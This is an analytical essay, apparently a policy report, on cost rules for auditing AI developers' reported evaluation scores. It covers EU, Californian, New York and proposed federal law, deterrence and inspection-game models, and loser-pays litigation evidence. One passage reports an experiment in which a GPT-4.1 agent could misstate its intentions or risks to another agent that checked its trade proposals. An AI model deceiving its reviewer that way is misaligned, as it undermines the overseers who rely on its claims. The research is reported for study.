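A system card can contain dozens of scores, so an auditor may find that most are accurate and one is not. When a royalty audit finds several errors, the royalty rules subtract total overpayments from total underpayments, which works because every error is in dollars. A coding score that is 6 points too low doesn't make up for a safety score that is 6 points too high, since different people may rely on each one.

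AHRI takes the opposite approach. If any of a product's certified ratings is outside the tolerance, the product fails and the manufacturer owes the full cost of the challenge test. This rule is reasonable for a few ratings measured on the same machine, but it would be harsh on an AI developer with 20 audited scores. Even if all 20 were accurate, a false-finding rate of 4% per score would make it more likely than not that at least one failed.

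Charging separately for each result would reduce the problem. If checking 20 scores cost $100,000, divided equally among the scores, the developer would pay $5,000 for each confirmed error. A developer whose scores were all accurate would pay about $4,000 on average because of false findings, compared with more than $55,000 under AHRI's approach. In a real audit, some work, such as getting the harness to run, would apply to every score, and the parties would have to agree on how to divide its cost.

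Under the cable rule, an initial finding also determines how much more can be audited. An auditor can normally examine only two of a cable company's statements, but if there is a net underpayment of 5% or more, the copyright owners can extend the audit to earlier statements that are still within the time limit. For an operator with many cable systems, the first audit covers a sample of up to 10% of them. If it finds an underpayment of that size, a new audit can cover up to 30%.

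An AI auditor could likewise start with a random sample of a system card's scores and check more only after confirming an error. This would keep the first bill low for whoever pays it. Because a random sample could easily miss a single bad score, the auditor should always include the score the challenger questioned.

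## What do AI laws and bills say about false reports and audit costs?

An EU rule that can apply to AI closely resembles the UK's practice of charging a company for product tests only when the product fails. American lawmakers have relied more on fines for false statements, both in state laws and in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill pending in Congress. Most of these rules cover only some of what developers publish. For example, a developer may have to report whether its model could help someone build a weapon, but can choose whether to report its coding scores.

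| Law or bill | Must developers report results? | Must anyone audit them? | What can follow a false report? | Who pays for the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for AI systems | Yes, the accuracy of high-risk systems | No general duty, but authorities can test | Fines, correction or withdrawal | The company, if its system breaks the rules and the country allows cost recovery |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, to regulators on request | No, but the European Commission can evaluate a model | Fines | The AI Act doesn't charge the developer |
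| California's SB 53 | Yes, on catastrophic risks | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on catastrophic risks | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No rule |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | These laws regulate auditors | Presumably whoever orders the audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, on catastrophic risks | Only whether the company follows its safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation per day, if the developer knew | The developer, whatever the audit finds |

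### Cost recovery in the EU

Article 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product checks, lets member states authorize their authorities to reclaim all their costs, which can include testing and storage, from a company whose product breaks EU rules. An authority that tests a product and finds nothing wrong can't use the article to recover its costs. This makes it a conditional cost rule in which a public authority is the only challenger.

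The regulation originally applied to a list of laws on manufactured products. The European Union left it to later product laws to specify whether the regulation covered them too. Article 74 of the AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems.

However, a false test result isn't automatically a breach. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and states in the instructions that it is 90% accurate, but an authority repeats the company's test and gets 80%. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires the provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions. Once those duties apply to the product, the false figure could be a breach, and the company could have to pay for the authority's test. If the company had instead exaggerated a coding score in a blog post, the authority would probably have no breach of the AI Act to justify charging for the test.

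Article 15 has no equivalent of the 10% threshold in royalty audits, so how much noise is allowed depends on what the authority counts as an inaccurate declaration. If the authority ran a small test once and treated a two-point shortfall as a breach, it could charge a company for a difference that was due to chance.

Authorities would have better access than most outside auditors. They can demand technical documents and access to embedded software, inspect premises without warning, and buy samples under a cover identity. In cases like Llama 4's, it would help to buy the product as an ordinary customer does.

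An authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before deciding against it. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. Unlike the UK appliance rules, Article 15 does not bar authorities from recovering unnecessary costs, but the regulation requires them to use their investigative powers proportionately.

Under the AI Act, the hospital could complain to an authority without paying for a test, but it couldn't make the authority run one. Article 15 permits member states to adopt cost recovery but doesn't require it, so a company that reports a false accuracy figure might pay for the test in one member state but not in another.

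Somebody also has to pay the laboratory before the result is known. The regulation lets the Commission designate public laboratories that test products at authorities' request, and the EU can help finance them. A challenger with a good case but little money would find this much easier than paying AHRI's upfront fee.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Most of the disputed scores described so far, such as those of GPT-6 Astra and o3, are for general-purpose models, which have separate rules under the AI Act. Developers of these models generally have to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it.

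Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches such as giving it incorrect or misleading information. The fine doesn't depend on the cost of the evaluation, and the Act doesn't provide for the Commission to bill the developer for that cost.

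Article 15 doesn't fill this gap, because it lets member states allow their own authorities to reclaim costs, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The EU's conditional rule therefore suits the recruitment software better than the model inside it, even if both have a false score. Extending cost recovery to the Commission's evaluations would be a fairly small change to the law, but the Commission would still need a specific claim to check.

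### Fines without audits in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results, when they release a new frontier model. They must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. A large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

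Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 40% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and an outsider finds a result of 48%. If the developer's logs showed 48% and an employee mistyped the number, the state could argue that publishing such an important result unchecked was unreasonable. If the logs showed 40% and a later run gave 48% by chance, the exception should protect the developer. In either case, SB 53 has no rule on who pays the outsider.

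New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar reporting duties. It also relies on penalties and doesn't require an outside audit.

### California's rules for auditors

California has since decided to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Older descriptions of SB 813 as a failed bill are out of date, since CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes.

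Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from January 1, 2029, according to a summary on Mondaq. They may not audit a company if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They must describe the limits of each audit in their report, and keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. In a dispute over costs, a second auditor could use those records to check how the first reached its conclusion.

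The hospital's audit might fall outside these rules. They cover audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a model solved 350 of 500 programming tasks isn't clearly such an audit. Checking the cyberattack result in an SB 53 report comes closer, especially if the auditor also examines how the developer produced it.

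SB 813 lets auditors with enough expertise apply to the state for designation as independent verification organizations (IVOs). If somebody later sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives developers some reason to pay for an audit voluntarily. But as Mondaq describes it, the benefit comes from having had an audit, and it isn't clear how much courts would hold a bad result against the developer.

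On September 18, Newsom ordered state officials to bring forward parts of the new system, including the auditor registry, and to recommend by November 16 whether IVOs should verify frontier companies' transparency reports and risk assessments. Such verification would come much closer to auditing reported results than the two laws do. Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027, as the registry's deadline.

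### What developers would have to report under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create national rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When releasing a new model, they would have to publish a transparency report containing every catastrophic risk assessment they made under their safety frameworks, the results, and how far third parties were involved. Parts of the report would have to be machine-readable, with the stated aim of making claims about models easier to verify.

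The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve, for example, help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack conducted without meaningful human oversight. An ordinary coding benchmark would rarely be part of an assessment of such risks, so the hospital's 70% score would most likely still fall under consumer protection law and the terms of the purchase contract.

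The bill would bar developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, about anything the transparency report must cover. The ban on false impressions could matter because a developer that ran a dangerous-capability test ten times and published only the lowest score might have reported that run accurately but still misled readers about the danger.

The bill exempts reasonable statements that a developer made in good faith. This exception may add little, because a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely make it in good faith. It could, however, protect a deliberate simplification such as a rounded score.

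Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million, and every day it continued would count as another violation. A false statement that remained in violation for 30 days could cost up to $30 million, far more than a typical re-run. But to collect the penalty, the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, would have to show that the developer knew the statement was false. Under California's SB 53, a careless mistake may be enough, so the mistyped 40% might violate that law but not the federal bill.

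Once an auditor had shown the developer that the correct figure was 48%, the developer could hardly repeat 40% in its next transparency report and claim not to know. But the bill doesn't explicitly require a developer to correct an honest mistake in the original report or to pay the person who found it. A conditional cost rule would apply to this kind of error.

The bill is stricter about some other statements. A large developer that put false information in its registration with the government would owe $10,000 a day, even if it didn't know the information was false. It seems odd to be stricter about a registration form than about the results of a weapons test, although the maximum penalty for a false registration is much lower.

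### Who would check those reports, and at whose expense

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside review, neither of which is mainly an audit of reported results. In one, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year to determine whether they had substantially complied with their own safety frameworks, which set out how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor could discover a false score, for instance if a company had promised a certain test in its framework and the auditor found from the records that nobody had run it.

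The annual auditor would have access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying or even note-taking. These limits may be sensible for a weapons test, but an auditor who can't keep the outputs will struggle to give a second auditor the evidence behind a disputed finding.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. Both would have to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years.

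The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill defines an assessment as a review by an IVO, so this power seems to be for checking the IVO's findings. The official could use it to check a developer's own test score only if the IVO had already examined that score.

These reviews would follow something close to a developer-pays rule. The bill requires the developer to "retain" the auditor and the IVO, and nothing in it lowers the developer's costs if the reviewers find no problems. Charging the developer either way makes sense for reviews this broad, as it does for the FCA's skilled-person reviews. The government would also collect registration fees from large developers, but only enough to run the registry, so the fees wouldn't create a pooled fund for audits.

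### Keeping the auditor's fee the same

The bill lets a developer pay its annual auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. A conditional cost rule is still compatible with this restriction if the auditor earns the same fee whatever the result, and the result decides only who pays that fee.

Suppose an audit of the hospital's 70% score costs $60,000. The table compares four ways of paying for it.

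| Arrangement | Auditor's fee if the score is right | Auditor's fee after a confirmed error | What the auditor gains from finding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital pays in advance, and the developer reimburses it after a confirmed error | $60,000 | $60,000 | Nothing |
| The hospital owes $20,000 if the score is right; the developer owes $60,000 if it is wrong | $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
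| The auditor charges only after confirming an error | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| The developer pays $60,000, plus $20,000 if the score is right | $80,000 | $60,000 | It loses $20,000 |

Only the first arrangement gives the auditor no direct financial interest in the finding. Auditors have some room for judgment, for example when deciding whether a missing setting explains a gap, and even a careful auditor might lean towards the finding that pays $40,000 more.

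Even if the invoices are equal, an auditor who is paid after the audit would prefer to invoice a rich developer if the hospital might not pay. With a 10% chance of nonpayment, a $60,000 invoice to the hospital is worth only $54,000 on average. Paying the auditor in advance avoids this problem. It also fits the bill's wording better, because the developer would be reimbursing the hospital and would never make a payment to the auditor that depended on the result.

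Paying auditors by the hour for extra work creates a similar problem. An auditor who finds a suspicious gap will need more runs and staff time, and so earns more when the first results look bad. A fixed price for each step would help, as long as somebody other than the auditor approved the next step.

The ban applies only to the annual compliance audit, and the part of the bill on IVOs doesn't repeat it. Section 3 would instead require the Under Secretary to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, including a requirement that they disclose their funding sources. Those rules could forbid fees that depend on results, but a disclosure requirement alone would not. A licensed IVO would also have to submit accurate reports, which would limit the harm from a bad fee arrangement but wouldn't remove the incentive to misreport.

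Under Section 3, an IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction, and could show that the failure happened because the developer didn't make it. Even with a fixed fee, then, an IVO might find it safer to report too many problems than too few. This would do little harm if it only led to an extra recommendation, but under a conditional cost rule, a developer could have to pay even though its report was accurate. Separately, an auditor may not be independent of the company that chooses it.

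### Where the bill stands, and what states could still do

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

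The terms may already be changing. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Another House Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

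The main announced change is that the November version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, another frontier safety law, as the kind of law that clause was aimed at.

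This difference could decide whether a state may adopt a conditional cost rule for safety results. The July version would probably forbid a state from making developers pay for audits that confirm errors in their catastrophic-risk reports. Under the November version, the state could argue that its rule was more protective. Developers might reasonably object to a different cost rule in each state, since they publish one transparency report for the whole country. The tech trade group CCIA made a similar complaint about fragmented regulation this year when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, which he then signed.

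Even the July version leaves states free to set rules for their own AI purchases. A state could require any developer that sells to its public hospitals to accept a conditional cost clause specifying the score, the model version, the tolerance and the auditor. A private hospital could ask for the same clause without any new law, though a large developer might refuse it for a single customer.

Only the EU's cost-recovery rule, among the laws and bills described here, clearly ties the cost of a check to a finding against the company, and member states can choose whether to use it.

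## Does paying for the audit deter a developer from misreporting?

Suppose the developer knows that its model solves 70% of the 500 tasks and is thinking of reporting 78%. The higher score would bring in sales, but it could also lead to an audit and a bill. The bill discourages the developer from exaggerating only to the extent that the developer could avoid it by reporting 70%.

### What a false score costs the developer

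Let G be the developer's gain from the higher score, such as the profit on extra sales, and let p be the chance that somebody audits the reported score. Let d be the detection rate for a false report and f the false-finding rate for an accurate one. After a confirmed error, a developer under the conditional rule loses K, the price of the audit, and S, all other losses, including fines and lost customers.

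A developer that misreports gains G and expects to lose pd(S + K). A developer that reports accurately still expects to lose pf(S + K), because auditors make mistakes. So misreporting doesn't pay when

G < p(d − f)(S + K)

Under the developer-pays rule, the developer owes K after any audit. It expects to lose p(dS + K) if it misreports and p(fS + K) if it doesn't. The cost of the audit is the same either way, so it drops out and leaves

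G < p(d − f)S

Under the requester-pays rule, the developer never owes K, and the condition is the same. So for a given chance of an audit, the audit's cost gives the developer a reason to report accurately only under the conditional rule.

The conditional rule has a fairly small deterrent effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an audit, and the auditor charges $200,000 to re-run the test and search for omitted runs. Suppose also that the detection rate is 85% and the false-finding rate is 4%, as in the earlier example with 500 tasks, a 5-point tolerance and an 8-point overstatement. The rule then adds 0.10 × (0.85 − 0.04) × $200,000, or $16,200, to the expected cost of misreporting. An accurate developer would expect to pay $800 for audits under this rule, compared with $20,000 under the developer-pays rule.

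Even a 10% chance of an audit may be optimistic. US tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995 (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*). At that rate, the $16,200 would fall to about $2,750.

A $1 million fine, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, would add $81,000 to the expected cost of misreporting if every confirmed error led to it. Some confirmed errors probably wouldn't, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. If only one in five did, the fine would deter as much as charging the developer $200,000 for the audit after every confirmed error. This is a good argument for the cost rule, since the developer would have to pay for the audit even when the mistake was honest.

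But a better score can easily be worth more than either. If S is $1 million, the combined deterrent is $97,200, and a single contract with a profit of $300,000 would make the false score worthwhile. With a 10% chance of an audit, the developer's losses from a confirmed error would have to be about $3.7 million to outweigh that profit. A leading developer might gain far more than $300,000 from a headline result, and the audit bill would be a negligible expense for it.

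The deterrent also depends on how much the developer exaggerates, because larger errors are easier to detect. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Overstatement | Detection rate | Deterrent from the audit bill alone | Deterrent with $1 million in other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 25% | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| 5 points | 50% | $9,200 | $55,000 |
| 8 points | 85% | $16,200 | $97,000 |
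| 12 points | 99% | $19,000 | $114,000 |

The threat of paying for the audit does little to deter a developer from adding three points to its score. It also deters a 30-point lie barely more than a 12-point one, because detection is almost certain for both and the bill is the same. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this problem as "marginal deterrence". People who are going to break a rule anyway need a reason not to break it more badly, and fines that rise with the size of the error would provide one.

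The rule looks more useful against carelessness, because a careless developer is saving the cost of checking its work, not deliberately misreporting to win a $300,000 contract. Suppose a second engineer could recheck a score for $1,000 and reduce the chance of an 8-point error from 10% to 2%. Under the conditional rule, the audit bill alone would make the recheck worth 0.08 × $16,200, or about $1,300, so the developer should pay for it. Including the other $1 million in losses, the recheck would be worth about $7,800.

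### The audit bill as a penalty

The deterrence condition comes from a standard account of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offense when it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. An authority could therefore halve the number of audits, double the penalty and get the same deterrence for less money.

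A legislature can double a fine to deter misreporting, but it can't raise the amount due under a cost rule in the same way, because the auditor sets the price. The deterrent also shrinks as audits get cheaper. If a $5,000 re-run is enough to check the score, the conditional rule adds only about $400 to the expected cost of misreporting.

Becker also cites estimates for seven felonies in which the likelihood of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of punishment did. If AI companies respond in the same way, frequent audits would deter misreporting more than large audit bills would, though companies with lawyers and accountants may well respond differently.

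False findings also weaken the deterrent, because a developer that might be billed even after reporting honestly has less to lose by misreporting. Polinsky and Shavell, who credit the economist Ivan Png with stressing this point in 1986, extend Becker's model to mistaken verdicts and get the same factor, d − f, in different notation. On a 100-task benchmark with a 5-point tolerance, where the detection rate d is 68% and the false-finding rate f is 22%, the $16,200 falls to $9,200.

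When a rule punishes people for falling short of a standard, the risk of being punished by mistake can make them too careful. A developer could protect itself against false findings by reporting 68% when it measured 70%. On the 500-task benchmark, this would cut its false-finding rate from about 4% to about 1%, and save it roughly $3,600 on average if a finding would cost it $1.2 million. That saving is small, and a developer in a close race with a rival would probably report the full 70%. Still, developers have an incentive to understate their results, which also misleads customers.

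Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, concluded that a violator should pay the cost of imposing the fine as well as for the harm. They put the best fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection, plus the cost of imposing the fine. In their example, a polluter causes $10,000 of harm, has a 50% chance of getting caught and costs the state $3,000 to fine, so the fine should be $23,000. The polluter then expects to pay $11,500, which equals the harm plus the expected cost of imposing the fine.

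The theory leaves fixed costs, such as routine tests of a lake's water, out of the penalty because the agency would spend that money whether or not a particular firm polluted. If a public body chooses which AI scores to audit at random, it audits accurate and false ones equally often, so a false report causes no additional audits. The cost of these audits is therefore also fixed, and the theory would leave it out of the penalty and rely on a larger fine for deterrence.

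If a suspicious score prompted the hospital's challenge, the developer caused the expense, and the theory supports charging it slightly more than the $200,000 audit cost. Auditors catch only 85% of 8-point overstatements, so each developer they catch would have to pay $200,000 divided by 0.85, or about $235,000, to cover the audits that miss an overstatement. Under a plain conditional rule, the challengers or the public pay for those audits.

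### When would the hospital ask for an audit?

These calculations treat the chance of an audit as fixed, but the cost rule also affects how often people ask for one. Suppose a confirmed error is worth B = $300,000 to the hospital, perhaps because it can avoid buying an inadequate model. Let q be the hospital's estimate of the chance that an audit would confirm an error.

Under the requester-pays rule, the hospital spends K for certain and gains B with probability q. It should ask if qB is more than K, which means q must be above K/B, or 67%. Under the conditional rule, it pays only if the audit doesn't confirm an error. It should ask if qB is more than (1 − q)K, which means q must be above

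K/(B + K) = $200,000/$500,000 = 40%

Under the developer-pays rule, any chance of a finding is enough reason to audit. Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement Vs. Trial*, analyzed the equivalent decision in lawsuits, which is whether to sue, under four methods of allocating legal costs.

The conditional rule makes the most difference when an audit costs a lot compared with what the challenger could gain. For the $60,000 audit in earlier examples, the hospital would request an audit if the chance of a false score was above 20% under the requester-pays rule, or 17% under the conditional rule. It would therefore behave in much the same way under both. It would never request a $400,000 audit under the requester-pays rule, even if it were certain the score was false, because the audit would cost more than the finding was worth. Under the conditional rule, it would request one if the chance of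 a false score was above 57%.

Academics would still rarely ask for an audit. If a confirmed error were worth $20,000 to a researcher, in reputation and future grants, the researcher would have to be 91% sure of winning before risking $200,000. A rival that could use the finding to win a large customer might ask if it were only 10% or 20% sure. Under a conditional rule, the people with the most to gain commercially would probably bring most of the challenges.

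### When each side anticipates the other

If developers almost always reported accurately, the hospital would stop paying for audits, and developers would then exaggerate their results. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing how often it misreports or audits, given what the other side is doing.

Suppose that misreporting is worth G = $300,000, that other losses from a finding are S = $1 million, and that the other numbers stay the same. Let m be the share of reports that are false. The chance that an audit confirms an error is then

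q = 0.85m + 0.04(1 − m) = 0.04 + 0.81m

The hospital is indifferent about asking for an audit when q equals its threshold. Under the conditional rule, 0.04 + 0.81m = 0.40 gives m = 44%. Under the requester-pays rule, the threshold of 67% gives m = 77%. If developers misreported less often than the rate for the rule in force, the hospital would stop asking for audits, and misreporting would become safe again.

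The developer is indifferent about misreporting when its gain equals the expected loss. Under the conditional rule, this happens when the hospital audits with probability

p = $300,000/(0.81 × $1,200,000) = 31%

Under the requester-pays rule the developer risks only $1 million, so the hospital has to audit 37% of the time. The table also includes the developer-pays rule with no limit on requests.

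| | Requester pays | Conditional rule | Developer pays, unlimited requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 77% | 44% | 0% |
| Chance of an audit | 37% | 31% | 100% |
| False reports that no audit catches, as a share of all reports | 53% | 33% | 0% |
| Average audit cost per report | $74,000 | $62,000 | $200,000 |

These numbers illustrate how the incentives interact. They aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured what a false score is worth to an AI developer or what a finding is worth to a hospital. The direction of the change depends less on the assumptions. For example, this calculation assumes that the hospital values a false finding as much as a real one, which might be true of a rival but seems wrong for a customer. If only real errors are worth $300,000 to the hospital, misreporting falls from 78% to 46% instead of from 77% to 44%.

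The conditional rule does better than the requester-pays rule here on both misreporting and cost. The developer-pays rule eliminates misreporting, even though it removes K from the developer's calculation, because the hospital loses nothing by auditing and so audits everything. But it costs more than three times as much, and auditors would wrongly fault 4% of developers. In practice, somebody would have to ration the audits, and the result would depend on how they did it.

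Misreporting falls because the hospital gets its money back, not because the developer pays. If a public fund reimbursed the hospital after a confirmed error without billing the developer, misreporting would still fall to 44%, with an audit rate of 37%. If instead the developer had to pay $200,000 to the government and the hospital got nothing back, misreporting would stay at 77% and the audit rate would fall to 31%.

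Larger penalties have an equally odd effect, which is that more false reports escape detection. If S doubled to $2 million under the conditional rule, the hospital would need to audit only 17% of the time to keep the developer indifferent between honest reporting and misreporting. Misreporting would stay at 44%, and the share of reports that were false and undetected would rise from 33% to 38%. This is a known feature of inspection games, and it depends on the inspector auditing only when it expects to gain. It shows why a fine needs somebody with a reason to look for violations, not that fines don't work.

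The cost rule also can't deter a developer that would gain more than $972,000 by misreporting. Even if the hospital audited every score, a false report would cost the developer only 0.81 × $1.2 million, or $972,000, more than an accurate one, so such a developer would do best to misreport every time.

### Committing to random audits

The hospital's main weakness in this game is that it can't credibly promise to keep auditing. Developers know that once they all reported accurately, an audit would have a 4% chance of a finding, and the hospital would lose an average of $180,000 each time it requested one.

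A public body could make that promise if it had a budget and a rule for choosing scores at random. To stop misreporting altogether in the example, it would have to audit slightly more than 31% of reports under the conditional rule, or 37% if the developer never paid. The conditional rule would save the public body about $12,000 per report, because the threat of having to pay helps deter the developer and fewer audits are needed. With accurate reports, the public body would still pay for 96% of the audits.

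In his 1979 work on costly verification, Robert Townsend studied a lender that incurs a cost to check a borrower's income, and derived contracts under which the lender checks only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay. The equivalent for AI would be to audit only surprisingly good scores. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that checking such claims at random can work better than checking all of them, because the threat of an audit can be enough to deter false claims.

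Developers might instead decide how often to misreport first, and auditors then respond. *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2026) models people who exaggerate to get larger benefits, such as federal employees in Washington, D.C., who overstate their commuting costs. An administrator can audit them at a cost and fine those who lied. In the main model's equilibrium, the administrator never audits, because people keep their misreporting just low enough that an audit isn't worth its cost. If the same were true of the hospital, developers would misreport slightly less than 44% of the time and the hospital would never ask for an audit.

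This is another reason not to judge a cost rule by the number of audits. If a year passes without a challenge, developers may have reported accurately, or they may have learned how much exaggeration their customers would tolerate.

Jalota and colleagues also assume that the fine is at least as large as the audit cost, since auditing wouldn't otherwise be economically viable. They find that a suitably budgeted audit program costs no more in total than leaving the fraud unchecked. With more than two types of user, this result requires a mild condition on the fine. Their administrator saves money by paying out less in benefits. A public body that audited AI scores would have no such savings, and the gains from auditing would go to customers instead.

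*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) comes closer to testing the condition itself, in an experiment with AI agents. One GPT-4.1 agent proposed financial trades and another approved or rejected them. The proposing agent could misstate its intentions or risks, and the researchers varied the chance of an audit and the penalty for getting caught. Bad approvals stayed rare in all the settings, even when the approving agent checked only a few claims. The rule that proposals needed specific, checkable claims may therefore have done more to prevent bad approvals than the threat of a penalty. The results also may not apply to executives deciding what to put in a launch post, since they come from language models in a simulation.

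### Evidence from loser-pays lawsuits

No one seems to have directly tested whether a conditional audit rule makes companies report more accurately. The nearest well-studied rule is the "English rule," under which the loser of a lawsuit pays the winner's legal costs. Under the "American rule," each side pays its own.

Florida used the English rule for medical malpractice claims between 1980 and 1985, which let economists compare it with the American rule. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that patients won more often at trial under the English rule, and that both jury awards and settlements were larger. The average award to patients who won was $321,346, compared with $215,828 under the American rule, in 1980 dollars. Hughes and Snyder attribute this to stronger claims reaching trial or settlement, because patients with weak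 cases didn't want to risk paying the doctor's lawyers.

It is hard to be sure, because the rule can also change which cases settle. If more of the strong cases went to trial, average awards would rise even if the claims as a whole were no better. Hughes and Snyder corrected for this with a statistical model that relies on strong assumptions. *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) used a larger set of Florida claims and weaker assumptions to calculate the highest and lowest effects consistent with the data.

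Helland and Yoon also found that settlements were larger under the English rule, averaging $321,401 in 2011 dollars, compared with between $141,802 and $268,186 under the American rule. The median jury award rose too, from $225,071 to at least $334,639, but the effect on the average jury award could have been positive or negative. When they allowed the rule to affect which claims patients dropped, the finding about trials still held, but the one about settlements didn't hold under the most extreme assumptions.

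Helland and Yoon disagree with Hughes and Snyder about what happened before trial. The table uses Helland and Yoon's figures and those they quote from Hughes and Snyder. Hughes and Snyder's results on dropped and settled claims come from an earlier paper.

| | Hughes and Snyder: English rule | Hughes and Snyder: American rule | Helland and Yoon: English rule | Helland and Yoon: American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
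| Patient dropped the claim | 53.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| Claim settled, if not dropped | 87.6% | 81.1% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Patient won at trial | 21.6% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

Helland and Yoon looked only at claims that patients had filed in court, which explains why fewer of the claims in their data were dropped. It doesn't explain why the two teams' results differ in direction, because Helland and Yoon found the same pattern after adding unfiled claims. They suggest that the two teams may have defined trials differently, or that settlement rates were changing regardless of the rule. Both teams found that patients won more often, so that finding seems fairly solid. It is much less clear whether the rule led patients to abandon weak claims after making them.

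Patients and doctors also behaved as if the rule helped patients with good cases. Filings rose just before Florida went back to the American rule in October 1985, apparently because patients wanted the English rule to apply to their cases. Florida's doctors had pushed for the English rule, but by 1985 they wanted it repealed, after a court ordered a doctor to pay a patient's multimillion-dollar legal bill.

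None of this shows whether doctors became more careful. Helland and Yoon have to assume that the rule had no effect on patient safety, because their method treats the injuries under the two rules as comparable. For AI audits, the equivalent of patient safety is whether developers report accurately, so the best evidence on loser-pays rules does not measure the effect that matters most here.

*Litigation Spending and Care under the English and American Rules* (Massenot, Maraki and Thöni, 2021) tested care directly in a laboratory experiment. Some participants could pay to reduce the risk of harming others. If harm occurred, the two sides went to a simulated court, where spending more improved the chance of winning. Participants spent more in court under the English rule than under the American rule, and potential defendants took more care to avoid going to court. But when the two sides could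 settle out of court, the English rule no longer affected how much care people took.

The experiment gives the conditional rule only limited support, because much of the extra care came from the fear of an expensive court battle, and the cost of a fixed-price audit can't escalate in that way. The settlement result also suggests that the rule might lose some of its effect on the next score if a developer could pay the hospital to withdraw its request.

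Other experiments suggest that cost rules can have side effects. *An Experimental Analysis of the Structure of Legal Fees* found that the English rule led to fewer trials but much more spending on each one, so the average dispute cost more. *Legal Fees, Cost-Shifting Rules and Litigation* (2021) found that combining the English rule with lawyers who take a share of the winnings increased frivolous lawsuits. Something similar could happen with AI audits if a third party covered the hospital's losses in return for a share of what the hospital gained from a finding.

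The Florida results are hard to apply to AI, mainly because the conditional rule isn't really a loser-pays rule. A patient who lost under the English rule had to pay for both sides' lawyers. If the two sides' legal costs were equal, the rule made suing less attractive for any patient with less than a 50% chance of winning. A hospital that loses under the conditional rule pays only for the audit, as it would under the requester-pays rule, and if it wins, it's better off than it would be under the requester-pays rule.

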